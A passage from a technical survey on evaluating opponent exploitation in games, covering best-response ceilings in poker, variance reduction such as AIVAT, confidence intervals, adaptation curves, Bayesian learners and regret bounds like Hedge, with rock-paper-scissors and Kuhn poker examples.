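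The calculation for Leduc hold'em is the same but longer. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) report that it takes 30 microseconds. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) extended exact calculation to five games with 6 to 27 million information sets each, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Their program lists the probability of each sequence of the opponent's own moves, uses these to value each of the responder's sequences, then picks the best actions, working backwards from the end of the game. This representation is about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. Computing a best response took 11 to 47 seconds, whereas the standard software ran out of memory on the same games.

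*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to skip much of the game tree, which made it feasible to compute a best response in Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The no-limit version, where players can bet any number of chips, has more than 10^160 decision points, too many for anyone to compute an exact best response to an arbitrary strategy.

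### Lower bounds for large games

Any legal strategy that wins money from an opponent gives a lower bound on the ceiling, since the best response must earn at least as much. In a large game, the task is to find a strategy that earns close to the ceiling. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed a simple one called local best response, which needs access to the opponent's strategy.

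- It keeps a probability for each pair of cards the opponent could hold. After each action by the opponent, it multiplies each probability by how often the opponent would take that action with those cards, then rescales them to sum to 1.
- On its own turn, it values each possible bet by looking one step ahead. It calculates how often the opponent would fold, and treats the rest of the hand as if both players would check or call to the end.
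- It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if every other action loses money.

The bound can be loose, for example against an opponent who always calls. The best response to this opponent waits until all the cards are out, then bets its whole stack of 200 big blinds if it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half of its hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, so it earns 0.5 × 200 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response earned only 34.0, because it bets everything as soon as the odds are in its favour and can't back out if later cards go against it. It earned 49.0 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round of betting, and 0 when they allowed it only to fold or call.

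Even so, the method found large weaknesses in strong programs. The leading entries in the 2016 poker competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. Lisý and Bowling found that every program they tested was more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, who loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Close results between two programs are therefore weak evidence of how much a best response could win from either.

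Another approach is to train an exploiter, as Lanctot and colleagues did. An opponent with a fixed strategy is part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best reply. Timbers and colleagues combined a neural network with a tree search that samples the opponent's hidden cards at the correct probabilities. They tested it in Texas hold'em against three simple opponents whose ceilings they could calculate exactly.

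| Opponent | Share of exact value found by local best response | Share found by the trained exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always calls | 99.1% | 69% |
| Acts at random | 64.6% | 98.9% |

Local best response does well against the caller because the assumption it makes about the rest of the hand happens to be correct. Against the random player, it misses gains that require planning over several bets. Neither method is reliably better, so it makes sense to run both and keep the higher figure.

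A failed search also doesn't show that the opponent can't be exploited. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against chess programs at different stages of training. The exploiter beat the version with 50,000 training steps, but not those with 100,000 or more. They think the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

Two checks can expose a bad estimate of the ceiling, though neither can prove that the estimate for a large game is right. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), which studies takeover auctions, first tests its trained exploiter on a smaller auction where the exact answers are known. It creates strategies of known weakness by mixing equilibrium play with random play in different proportions, then compares the exploiter's results with the exact answers. *NashDreamer* (2026) takes the best of ten trained exploiters and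 flags the search as too short if that exploiter earns less against the strategy under test than the strategy earns against itself.

### How a low ceiling inflates the share

If the estimated ceiling is too low, the available gain in the denominator is too small and the captured share is too large:

reported share = true share × (true available gain / estimated available gain)

With a baseline of zero, an agent that wins 45 big blinds a hand from the opponent who always calls has a true share of 0.9. Its share would be 1.32 if the local best response figure of 34.0 were used as the ceiling.

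In real cases, the true ceiling is unknown. SlumBot is a strong no-limit poker program that researchers often use as a benchmark. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) compares three estimates of how much an exploiter can win from it, in thousandths of a big blind per hand: 1,259 for the trained exploiter of Timbers and colleagues, 1,388 for local best response, and 1,774 for the paper's own method, which solves the game a few moves ahead. With a baseline of zero, an agent that won 1,259 would have captured a share of 1.00, 0.91 or 0.71, depending on the estimate. That share could fall further if a better exploiter raised the estimated ceiling.

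So if an agent gains anything, a lower bound on the ceiling gives an upper bound on the share it captures. The last figure can be accurately reported as "at most 0.71". If the share is clearly above 1, the agent is a better exploiter than the one that set the ceiling, and the evaluator should raise the ceiling to at least the agent's payoff.

### How many rounds it takes

Luck makes the agent's average payoff uncertain. An agent that always plays rock against the scissors-heavy bot averages 0.4 a round. It wins or loses a point in 80% of rounds, so its squared payoff averages 0.8. The variance is therefore 0.8 − 0.4² = 0.64, and the standard deviation is 0.8 a round.

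After *n* independent rounds, the average has a standard error of 0.8/√*n*, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. To fix the captured share to within 0.1, the evaluator needs the payoff to within 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. In general:

rounds needed = (1.96 × standard deviation / (margin in the share × available gain))²

For the scissors-heavy bot, this is (1.96 × 0.8/0.04)², or about 1,540 rounds. The available gain is squared in the denominator, so measuring weak biases takes a very large number of rounds.

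| Opponent's rock, paper and scissors | Available gain | Rounds to fix the share within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.40 | 1,540 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.10 | 26,500 |
| 32.7%, 32.7%, 34.7% | 0.02 | 646,000 |

No-limit poker is far noisier. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) measured a standard deviation of about 26 chips, or 13 big blinds, per hand. Estimating a win rate to within 0.05 big blinds per hand would therefore take about 260,000 hands, which is affordable for small programs but not for large language models. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests such models, reports a cost of $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, so the same precision would cost at least $18,000 for each model.

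### Getting more from each round

The best remedy is to compute the agent's expected payoff exactly instead of sampling it. If the evaluator can read the agent's probabilities, the method that computes a best response can also do this. Against the scissors-heavy bot in rock-paper-scissors, the payoff is 0.4 × (*r* − *p*). Rudolph and colleagues' software calculates exact results between two strategies in their large games in roughly 30 to 90 seconds. If the agent is a black box, the evaluator can estimate its probabilities by querying it many times in the same situation. This is practical in Kuhn poker because each player has only six information sets.

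When hands have to be played, the evaluator can give the agent and the baseline player identical deals, as in *StratFormer*, and average the differences. Good cards help both players, so much of the luck cancels. Against the timid Kuhn opponent, who never bluffs and folds every Queen to a bet, the difference between the best response and equilibrium play has a variance of 2.64 per pair of hands with separate deals. Identical deals reduce it to 0.84, so the evaluator needs about a third as many hands.

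A control variate corrects for luck within a single player's results. It is a second quantity that the evaluator measures on the same hands and whose true average is already known. If *v* is the agent's payoff and *w* is the control variate, the corrected payoff is

*v* − *c* × (*w* − average of *w*)

The correction averages zero, so the expected payoff stays the same for any constant *c* fixed in advance. The best *c* multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between *v* and *w*.

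Even a crude control variate helps. Let *w* be +1 when the agent receives a King, 0 for a Queen and −1 for a Jack, so that *w* averages 0. Subtracting *w* from the best response's payoff against the timid opponent leaves the average at 1/6 but cuts the standard deviation from 1.21 to 1.07, so the estimate needs 23% fewer hands for the same precision.

AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced, applies this idea throughout a hand. It starts with an estimate of how much each situation is worth. For each card the dealer turns up, it subtracts the estimated value of the situation that followed and adds the average value over all the cards that could have come. It does the same for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known, and it averages over the private cards that player might have held. Burch and colleagues proved that the result is unbiased even if the estimates are poor,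 though better estimates remove more noise. In no-limit hold'em, the standard deviation fell from 26.0 to 8.1 chips, so the same precision required about a tenth of the hands.

AIVAT works well with scripted opponents because the evaluator knows their strategy even when the agent is a black box. Burch and colleagues tested nearly this case in Leduc, with an equilibrium player facing one that calls or raises at random. Using only the random player's strategy, they cut the standard deviation from 5.76 to 2.98, which means nearly three-quarters fewer hands are needed for the same precision. Using only the equilibrium player's strategy, they cut it to 1.44. Access to the agent's own probabilities can therefore reduce the standard deviation much further.

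Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, use AIVAT to score language models at no-limit hold'em and also report that it cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. *PokerSkill* uses the same benchmark but gives a factor of about 30. Its 5,000 hands per model would then be equivalent to 150,000 hands scored without AIVAT, compared with 50,000 at a factor of ten.

An evaluator who tunes AIVAT's situation values on the test data can get almost any result, as Kim and Sandholm (2026) show in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. They chose values that minimised the variance on 10,000 published hands between the poker program Pluribus and professional players. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. To avoid this, the evaluator has to fix the values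 before seeing the data.

An evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary 95% interval and stops as soon as it looks conclusive will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines AIVAT with intervals that remain valid however often they are checked.

### The confidence interval of a share

If the ceiling and baseline are exact, the standard error of the captured share is the standard error of the agent's payoff divided by the available gain. Often the ceiling and baseline are estimates too. Murgoci and colleagues calculated their equilibrium payoffs exactly in Kuhn poker, but in Leduc they simulated 20,000 hands against each opponent, which gives each payoff a standard error of roughly 0.03 chips if the standard deviations are like those Burch and colleagues found. The equilibrium payoff against Nit, the tightest training opponent, is 0.032 chips, so it is barely distinguishable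 from zero.

When the three estimates are independent, the usual approximation for the standard error (SE) of the share *S* is:

SE(*S*)² ≈ [SE(agent)² + (1 − *S*)² × SE(baseline)² + *S*² × SE(ceiling)²] / (available gain)²

The share is not very sensitive to errors in the baseline when the agent's payoff is near the ceiling, or to errors in the ceiling when it is near the baseline. Suppose an agent earned 0.30 a hand from Nit, also over 20,000 hands. Nit's ceiling is 0.604, so the agent's share above equilibrium would be 0.27/0.57 = 0.47. If the agent's and the equilibrium's payoffs each have a standard error of 0.03 and the ceiling is exact, the 95% interval is about ±0.12.

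The approximation breaks down when the available gain is uncertain and close to zero. Fieller's method, a standard alternative for ratios, keeps every value of *S* for which the agent's gain minus *S* times the available gain is statistically compatible with zero. The interval can then be infinitely wide, which is correct if there may have been nothing to win. Neither method accounts for a ceiling that is too low because the exploiter was weak, since playing more hands doesn't reduce that error.

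### Why a learning agent needs many matches

These formulas treat rounds as independent, but what a learning agent sees in early rounds affects its moves in later ones. Suppose an agent watches the scissors-heavy bot for a few rounds, then plays one move for the rest of a 1,000-round match. In nine matches out of ten it settles on rock and earns 0.4 a round. In the tenth it sees an unusual run of rocks, settles on paper and loses 0.4 a round. Ignoring the first few rounds, its true average is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32, a captured share of 0.8.

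An evaluator who runs one match and treats its 1,000 rounds as independent gets a standard error of 0.8/√1,000 = 0.025. A typical match would then give a share of about 1.0 ± 0.12, a range that excludes the true value. The standard deviation between match averages is actually about 0.24, almost ten times the evaluator's standard error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which move the agent settles on.

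The evaluator should therefore restart the agent for each match, take one average per match and calculate the standard error from those averages. Estimating this agent's share to within 0.1 takes about 140 matches, or 140,000 rounds, compared with 1,540 rounds for an agent that always plays rock. Reading the agent's exact probabilities in every round would hardly reduce that number, because doing so removes the luck within a match but not the differences between matches.

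## How fast the agent adapts

The share of available exploitation that a learning agent captures changes during a match, and an average over 1,000 rounds can't show whether the agent found the opponent's weakness in round 10 or round 500.

### The adaptation curve

An adaptation curve plots the captured share in each round, averaged over many independent matches. Three numbers summarise it:

- the number of rounds until the curve reaches a stated share, such as 0.8, and stays there
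- the final level, averaged over the last stretch of the match
- the average over the whole match, which determines what the agent wins.

The curve has to stay at the stated share because a noisy curve can cross it early by luck. Against the scissors-heavy bot, an agent playing rock has a standard deviation of 0.8 points a round, or 2 on the scale of the share, so each point on the curve needs 400 matches for a standard error of 0.1. Averaging can also hide sudden jumps. If an agent's share goes from 0 to 1 at a random moment in the first 100 rounds, the average curve climbs steadily even though the change is sudden in every match.

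These summaries can rank two agents differently. Suppose agent A captures none of the available exploitation for 10 rounds and 0.6 of it from then on, while agent B captures none for 100 rounds and all of it from then on.

| Match length | Average share, agent A | Average share, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 0.54 | 0 |
| 200 rounds | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 235 rounds | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 rounds | 0.59 | 0.90 |

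A claim that one agent adapts faster means little without the match length and the threshold share used. Agent A is the better exploiter in matches of up to 234 rounds, and agent B is better in matches longer than 235. A reaches a share of 0.5 ten times as fast as B but never reaches 0.8.

Scores based on trends can miss fast adaptation. *Poker Arena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, bases half of its adaptability score on a trend in expected winnings and the rest on changes in playing style, some of them measured over five-hand windows. An agent that finds the best response within a few hands and keeps playing it has almost no trend left to measure. A flat curve can also mean that the agent isn't learning at all. For example, an agent with no record of earlier rounds stays at whatever level its fixed strategy earns. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) scores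 adaptivity in language models only in runs with memory.

### How quickly a bias shows

Even a perfect learner needs some evidence. Suppose an agent counts the scissors-heavy bot's moves and plays whatever would have earned the most so far. After *n* rounds, always playing rock would have earned the number of scissors minus the number of papers, and always playing scissors would have earned the number of papers minus the number of rocks. Rock's total is higher by *n* − 3 × (number of papers), so the agent wrongly prefers scissors to rock whenever the bot happens to have played paper in more than a third of the rounds.

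The bot plays paper 20% of the time, so the count after *n* rounds averages 0.2*n*, with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 × *n*) = 0.4√*n*. A count of *n*/3 is 0.133*n*/(0.4√*n*) = √*n*/3 standard deviations above this average. The probability of the mistake is about Φ(−√*n*/3), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. This is 16% after 9 rounds, 5% after 25 and 1% after 49.

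Choosing paper is a bigger mistake but a rarer one, since it happens only if the bot has played scissors in less than a third of the rounds. With both mistakes included, the agent's average share is 0.76 in round 10 and 0.95 in round 26. Over a long match, the agent loses about seven rounds' worth of the available gain while learning. An evaluator who plotted this curve in blocks of 100 rounds would see 0.93 followed by 1.00 and miss nearly all of the learning, which happens within the first block.

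Milder biases take far longer to find. If the bot plays paper with probability 1/3 − *d*, the count of paper after *n* rounds falls short of *n*/3 by *dn* on average, while chance fluctuations grow only as √*n*. The agent's reliability depends on the ratio of the two, which is proportional to *d*√*n*, so if *d* is halved, the agent needs about four times as many rounds to be equally reliable. The next table shows this calculation for the three bots used earlier for sample sizes.

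| Bot's rock, paper and scissors | Available gain | Rounds until the mistake has a 5% chance | Rounds until it has a 1% chance | Counting agent's average share over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.40 | 24 | 49 | 0.99 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.10 | 510 | 1,020 | 0.88 |
| 32.7%, 32.7%, 34.7% | 0.02 | 13,400 | 26,800 | 0.34 |

After 1,000 rounds against the mildest bot, the agent still has about a one-in-three chance of ranking scissors above rock. The bot does have a weakness and the ceiling is correct, but no agent that doesn't know at the start which move the bot favours can collect most of the gain in that time. A share of 0.34 would be about as good as possible against the third bot, even though it would be a poor result against the first.

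The same difficulty affects attempts to decide whether there is anything to exploit. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) analysed 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors from each of 500 people, testing both how often they played each move and whether successive moves were independent. The combined test could not distinguish 305 of them (61%) from players choosing uniformly at random. The paper's conclusion that these people were playing uniformly at random is too strong, because after 50 rounds the frequency part of the test would flag the 30/30/40 bot only about 8% of the time.

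Used separately at the 5% level, the frequency test rejected random play for 36 people and the independence test for 210. Many of these people were therefore predictable in a way that an agent that only counts moves would never notice. In the extreme case, an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move equally often but loses every round to a player who has spotted the cycle. How fast an agent adapts depends partly on whether it looks for the right kind of pattern.

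### An ideal learner for comparison

An evaluator can account for the opponent's difficulty by comparing how much the agent captures with how much an ideal Bayesian learner would capture in the same number of rounds. The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might be using. It updates this distribution after each round and plays a best response to the distribution's average strategy. Ganzfried and Sun prove that any strategy has the same expected payoff against the whole distribution as against its average, so this response maximises the expected payoff of the next round. In rock-paper-scissors against a fixed mixed strategy, it also maximises the expected payoff of the whole match, because the learner sees the opponent's move whatever it plays, so it would learn no more by playing differently.

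If the prior treats the three moves alike, for example by starting each count at 1 instead of 0, the Bayesian learner makes the same choices as the counting agent, so the last column of the table also gives the Bayesian learner's scores. An agent that captures 0.30 gets almost 90% of the Bayesian learner's score against the mildest bot, but less than a third of it against the scissors-heavy bot. The Bayesian learner is optimal only on average over its prior, so another agent can beat it against a particular opponent.

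The prior has most influence early in a match. Suppose a learner knows in advance that the bot plays one move 60% of the time and the others 20% each, but not which move it favours. Its average share in round 10 is 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the learner that only counts. A confident but mistaken prior lowers the early share. Hoehn and colleagues gave a learner in Kuhn poker prior beliefs worth either 2 or 20 imaginary observations. The weaker priors did clearly better against the opponent reported in the paper, and the worst result came from a strong prior far from that opponent's true strategy. In an online appendix covering more opponents, they note that long-run results were similar for all of them, while early results varied with how well the prior fitted.

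An agent with a good prior can capture a high share of the available exploitation without learning anything. Ganzfried and Sun tested this in a small poker game where the opponent holds a King or a Jack, makes a big or a small bet, and never shows the card. The player holds a Queen and must call or fold. Against opponents drawn at random from the prior, an equilibrium player averaged −0.375 a hand, the exact Bayesian learner about 0, and a player who knew each opponent's strategy 0.4975. The Bayesian learner therefore captured 0.43 of the possible gain over equilibrium, and this share was the same before the first hand as after 25. The prior is the same for Kings and Jacks, and the learner can't tell them apart from bets alone, so it always calls and breaks even. An evaluator who saw only the final share might conclude that the learner had adapted.

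When the cards are sometimes visible, the prior should eventually stop mattering, but whether it does depends on the method. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) tested four Bayesian methods from the first seat in Kuhn poker, for 3,000 hands against each of 100 opponents drawn from the prior. The best response averaged 0.576 a hand, and the equilibrium strategy that did best against each opponent averaged 0.173. A method that searches all possible opponent strategies for the most probable one averaged 0.573, capturing 0.99 of the gap between those two averages. The other three methods, which choose among ten strategies sampled from the prior before the match, finished with shares between 0.90 and 0.95 and hardly improved after the first few hundred hands.

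Those three methods level off because the opponent's true strategy is almost never among the ten. Ganzfried gives a rock-paper-scissors example in which the opponent plays uniformly and the average of three sampled strategies is exactly uniform. As evidence accumulates, the learner still shifts all its weight to a single wrong sample, the one that fits the data slightly better than the others.

The simplest choice for an evaluator is to give the ideal learner a weak, symmetric prior and publish that prior with the result. If the agent has advance knowledge of the opponents, for example from training on similar ones, the ideal learner should have it too.

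### Paying for evidence

In poker, what an agent learns about its opponent depends on how it plays. In Kuhn poker, a first player who never opens with a bet never sees how the opponent responds to one. Ganzfried points out that an agent that always plays a best response to its current model of the opponent may not collect the evidence it needs to correct that model.

Hoehn and colleagues studied the loss from exploring by dividing each match into two phases. The learner first explored by always betting a Jack, always calling with a Queen and betting half its Kings, which forces as many showdowns as possible. At a chosen hand it stopped learning and played the best response to its estimate of the opponent for the rest of the match. Against the standard opponent described earlier, whose ceiling is 0.048 chips a hand, exploring loses about 0.021 chips a hand. A player who explored for 50 hands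 and then knew the opponent perfectly would expect to finish a 200-hand match about 6.2 chips ahead, out of a possible 9.7. That is an average share of 0.83, measured from the game value.

In practice, the estimate is still imperfect after 50 hands. The learner needed about 200 hands to get close to the ceiling against this opponent, and generally several hundred against the others. A second learner, which didn't model the opponent but chose among seven fixed strategies according to how much each had won, had not reached the ceiling after 900 hands. Hoehn and colleagues conclude that a player can realistically beat equilibrium play within 50 hands but should not expect maximal exploitation in a short match, even in a game this small.

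They also found that the exact timing of the switch doesn't matter much, and they recommend switching at hand 50 in matches of 50, 100, 200 or 400 hands. In a 50-hand match this leaves no time to exploit the opponent, so switching earlier must not have earned much more.

The agent can explore in some ways without lowering its guaranteed value. It learned more from the first player's equilibrium strategies with *k* (the probability of betting a King) above about 0.7 than from the others. These strategies open with a bet more often, which gives the agent more evidence of how often the opponent calls with a Queen.

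### Cards that stay hidden

Kuhn poker is unusually easy to learn from because a fold can reveal the opponent's card. If the first player bets a Jack and a sensible opponent folds, the opponent must have held the Queen, since they wouldn't fold a King. In larger games a fold hides the card, so an agent's estimates can stay wrong however long it plays.

Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, illustrates the problem with the example of an opponent who holds either a strong or a weak hand and responds to a bet. If the opponent calls, both players show their cards, but if the opponent folds, neither does. An agent that estimates the opponent's behaviour with strong hands from showdowns alone will find that the opponent always calls with them, because it never sees the strong hands that were folded. More data makes the estimate more precise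 but doesn't correct it. Two opponents can also fold equally often overall, one mostly with weak hands and the other mostly with strong ones. The agent can't tell them apart from the public betting record, even though it should respond to them differently.

The remedy is to deliberately play some hands through to showdown and infer the folds by subtraction. If the opponent is expected to hold a strong hand in 500 of 1,000 such situations, and the agent sees 400 strong hands at showdown, the opponent must have folded about 100. The number of hands needed is inversely proportional to how often these probes reveal a card and, as in rock-paper-scissors, to the square of the allowed margin of error.

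Guo tested the method on the last two betting rounds of a simplified hold'em, with a million hands per run and ten runs per condition. One learner used only the public betting record. The other two used 20% of their hands for public data and 80% for probes. One of them probed at random, and the other probed situations where the public record looked unusual. No learner could give up more than 0.5 chips per hand of its guaranteed value. Each cell of the next table shows the gain the learner could prove from its data, followed by the gain its strategy actually made.

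| Opponent's weakness | Public record only | Random probes | Targeted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds too often in the final round | 0.485 / 0.688 | 0.588 / 0.765 | 0.692 / 0.810 |
| Folds too often in the previous round | 0.045 / 0.080 | 0.071 / 0.138 | 0.093 / 0.126 |
| Calls at the wrong frequency | 0.232 / 0.310 | 0.294 / 0.397 | 0.297 / 0.377 |

Probing helped in every case. In the first row, targeted probes brought the actual gain to 98% of the 0.828 that a fully informed player could earn under the same safety limit. The evidence for targeting the probes is weaker. Targeting improved the gain the learner could prove, but random probes produced a slightly higher actual gain against the second opponent, and the difference against the third is within the noise.

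The clearest result comes from an opponent built to have the same public record as an equilibrium player, but with some of its folding moved between weak and strong hands. No amount of public data revealed an exploitable weakness, but a fixed mixture of probes detected it in all 100 runs of 3,000 hands, with no false alarms in 100 control runs. However, 3,000 hands is long for a poker match, and the method assumes that the opponent never changes during a run. When cards are hidden from the agent, an evaluator should also hide them from the ideal learner, because otherwise no agent could meet the standard it sets.

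### Opponents that change strategy

A long memory helps an agent exploit a fixed opponent but slows its adaptation when the opponent changes. Suppose the scissors-heavy bot switches, after 100 rounds, to playing rock 60% of the time. The best response becomes paper, but the counting agent still has about 60 scissors in its record. It takes another 200 rounds on average before paper scores better than rock against the full record. Until then the agent mostly plays rock, which earns nothing on average against the new strategy. In general, recovery takes twice as many rounds as were played before the switch.

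An agent that counts only the last 25 rounds recovers in about 17, but its share never rises much above 0.95 because it always works from a small sample. A longer window would raise its final share but slow its recovery. An evaluator can measure both by restarting the adaptation curve at the switch, with the new strategy's ceiling and baseline, and counting the rounds until the share reaches the threshold and stays there. Some switches don't test recovery because they leave the best response unchanged. For example, if the bot goes from playing scissors 60% of the time to 40%, with rock and paper still equally likely, the best response is still rock.

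Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAdapt-Poker*, use a similar measure in Leduc. They count the hands from when the opponent switches strategy until the agent's rolling average gain over an equilibrium player has stayed positive for a set number of hands. Their own agent compares the opponent's recent behaviour with its long-run behaviour and returns to equilibrium play when the two diverge. It recovered in 8.9 hands on average, or 24.9 without this check. Against an opponent who plays one way as bait and then switches, it took 11.9 hands, compared with 41.7 for an agent based on simple counts. An agent that always plays the best response to its model took 44.6 hands on average, but it won the most from weak opponents, 0.110 a hand compared with 0.072 for their own agent. Which of these two agents ranks higher therefore depends on how long the opponent keeps each strategy.

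These recovery times are shorter than they would be with a stricter threshold. Any positive gain counts as recovery, so an agent can recover while capturing 1% of what is available. The equilibrium player can never recover, because its gain over itself is always zero. Leaving sessions without a recovery out of the average would make an agent that often fails to recover seem to adapt faster than it does. Hu and colleagues treat these sessions as censored, meaning that the recovery time is known only to exceed the length of the session.

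Evaluators should measure recovery in payoffs rather than behaviour. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tracks how far players in a repeated cooperation game return to their earlier rate of cooperation after a partner changes strategy. But if the partner has stopped cooperating for good, returning to that rate may be a failure to adapt. Prediction accuracy is also an unreliable substitute for payoffs. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) proves that one model of an opponent can predict play better than another before a switch and still lead to worse decisions afterwards. This can happen when two kinds of opponent look the same under the agent's current play but require different responses later.

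An opponent that learns makes the curve harder to interpret, because exploiting it can change how it plays. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) gives the example of Libratus, a poker program that played a 120,000-hand match and, between sessions, computed new responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. Each use of a winning strategy shows the opponent what to defend against, so past wins can overstate what the strategy will earn next. A falling curve could mean that the agent is playing worse or that the opponent has improved, and the evaluator can tell which only by recalculating the ceiling as the opponent changes.

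## Regret against the best response to the opponent

In learning theory, an agent's regret over a match is the most it could have won minus what it did win, measured in points rather than as a share. Researchers have proved upper limits on the regret of many learning algorithms, and an evaluator can convert such a limit into the minimum share of the available exploitation that the algorithm is guaranteed to capture.

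Against a fixed mixed strategy, such as the scissors-heavy bot's, regret over *T* rounds is

regret = *T* × ceiling − agent's expected total payoff

Dividing by *T* gives the gap between the ceiling and the agent's average payoff. The captured share is 1 minus that gap as a fraction of the available gain, so

captured share = 1 − regret / (*T* × available gain)

The counting agent plays whichever move would have earned the most so far. It loses about seven rounds' worth of the available gain while it learns the scissors-heavy bot's bias. Its regret is therefore about 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 points, which gives a share of 0.93 over 100 rounds and 0.99 over 1,000. The next table converts its shares against the three biased bots into points.

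| Available gain per round | Counting agent's share over 1,000 rounds | Regret in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 0.34 | 13 |

The agent's regrets against the two milder bots are almost equal, although it captures most of the available gain against one bot and a third against the other. Regret in points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the available gain.

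Most of the theory concerns external regret, which compares the agent's total with what the best single move would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. An evaluator can calculate it from a record of the match without knowing the opponent's rule. It tends to be slightly larger than the shortfall from the ceiling, because the best move in hindsight is partly lucky. For example, every agent averages 0 against a bot that plays uniformly at random, but the best single move in hindsight earns an average total of about 27 points over 1,000 rounds. An upper limit on expected external regret is therefore also an upper limit on the expected shortfall from the ceiling.

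### What a regret guarantee is worth

Hedge is a standard algorithm with such a limit. It starts by giving every move equal weight and plays each move with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it raises the weights of moves that would have done well and lowers the others. The learning rate, η, sets the size of these changes.

De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give a short proof of the limit. With *K* moves and losses between 0 and 1, Hedge's regret is at most

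ln *K* / η + η*T* / 8

The first term comes from starting with equal weights, and the second comes from adjusting them in response to single rounds. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln *K* / *T*), where it equals √(*T* ln *K* / 2). Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so the limit doubles. Over 1,000 rounds it is 2 × √(1,000 × ln 3 / 2), or about 47 points. At this learning rate, the weight of a move that would have won rises by about 5% relative to one that would have tied, and the weight of a move that would have lost falls by about 5%.

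If the available gain is 0.4 a round, there are 400 points on offer. Hedge is then sure to capture at least 1 − 47/400 = 88% of them on average, whichever move the bot favours. If the available gain is 0.05 a round, the guarantee falls to 1 − 47/50, or about 6%, and below 0.047 it disappears. In general,

guaranteed share = 1 − √(2 ln 3 / *T*) / available gain

An opponent with an eighth of the available gain therefore requires a match 64 times as long for the same guarantee.

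The guarantee also depends on the constant in the limit. A simpler proof in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a limit exactly twice as high, which would guarantee only 77% of the gain from the scissors-heavy bot. The figures so far assume that Hedge knows the length of the match. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) describes a version that doesn't need the length because its learning rate shrinks during the match. That version's limit is about 66 points, which guarantees 83% of the gain.

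No algorithm can make worst-case regret grow more slowly than √*T*. Against the uniform bot, for example, no agent can avoid an average external regret of 27 points over 1,000 rounds, so Hedge's 47 is within a factor of two of the best possible limit.

Hedge's regret is usually below its guaranteed limit, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case. Against the scissors-heavy bot its regret is about 25 points, for a share of 0.94, still well short of the counting agent's 0.99. De Rooij and colleagues explain that the regret of the counting method, known as Follow-the-Leader, stops growing when the opponent's moves are independent draws from fixed probabilities and one move is clearly best. Hedge's regret typically keeps growing with √*T* even against these easy opponents.

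But the counting agent has no protection against difficult sequences. Suppose it breaks ties by playing rock, and the bot repeats the cycle paper, rock, scissors. The agent opens with rock and loses to paper. Scissors now has the best record, so the agent plays it and loses to rock. Paper then has the best record, so the agent plays it and loses to scissors. All three moves are now tied, and the cycle starts again. The agent loses all 1,000 rounds, while repeating any single move would have roughly broken even. Hedge would lose at most 47 points on average against the same bot. De Rooij and colleagues combine the two methods in an algorithm called FlipFlop. Its regret stays within a constant factor of the counting method's on easy sequences, and it keeps protection similar to Hedge's on hard ones.

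### Low external regret with nothing captured

Breaking even against a bot that repeats a three-move cycle is a poor result, since a player who recognised the cycle would win every round. External regret doesn't reflect this failure because it compares the agent only with players who play the same move every round.

External regret has the same weakness against SwitchBot, which never repeats a move. SwitchBot plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, so no single move wins points against it on average. A uniform random player therefore has an external regret of about zero, apart from luck. But the ceiling is about 500 points, because a player who looks at SwitchBot's last move can average 0.5 points a round.

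External regret is also close to zero when a uniform random player faces CopyBot, which plays whatever beats the agent's last move. CopyBot's moves are then uniformly random too, so no single move would have done well against them. But a player who cycled through rock, scissors and paper, in that order, would have won every round after the first.

The error can also go in the other direction. If the agent always plays rock, CopyBot answers with paper in every round after the first, and the agent loses 999 points over those rounds. Scissors would have won 999 points against the same papers, so the agent's external regret is 1,998. But if the agent had played scissors throughout, CopyBot would have answered with rock, and the agent would have lost just as much. The regret calculation holds the bot's moves fixed, even though they depend on the agent's.

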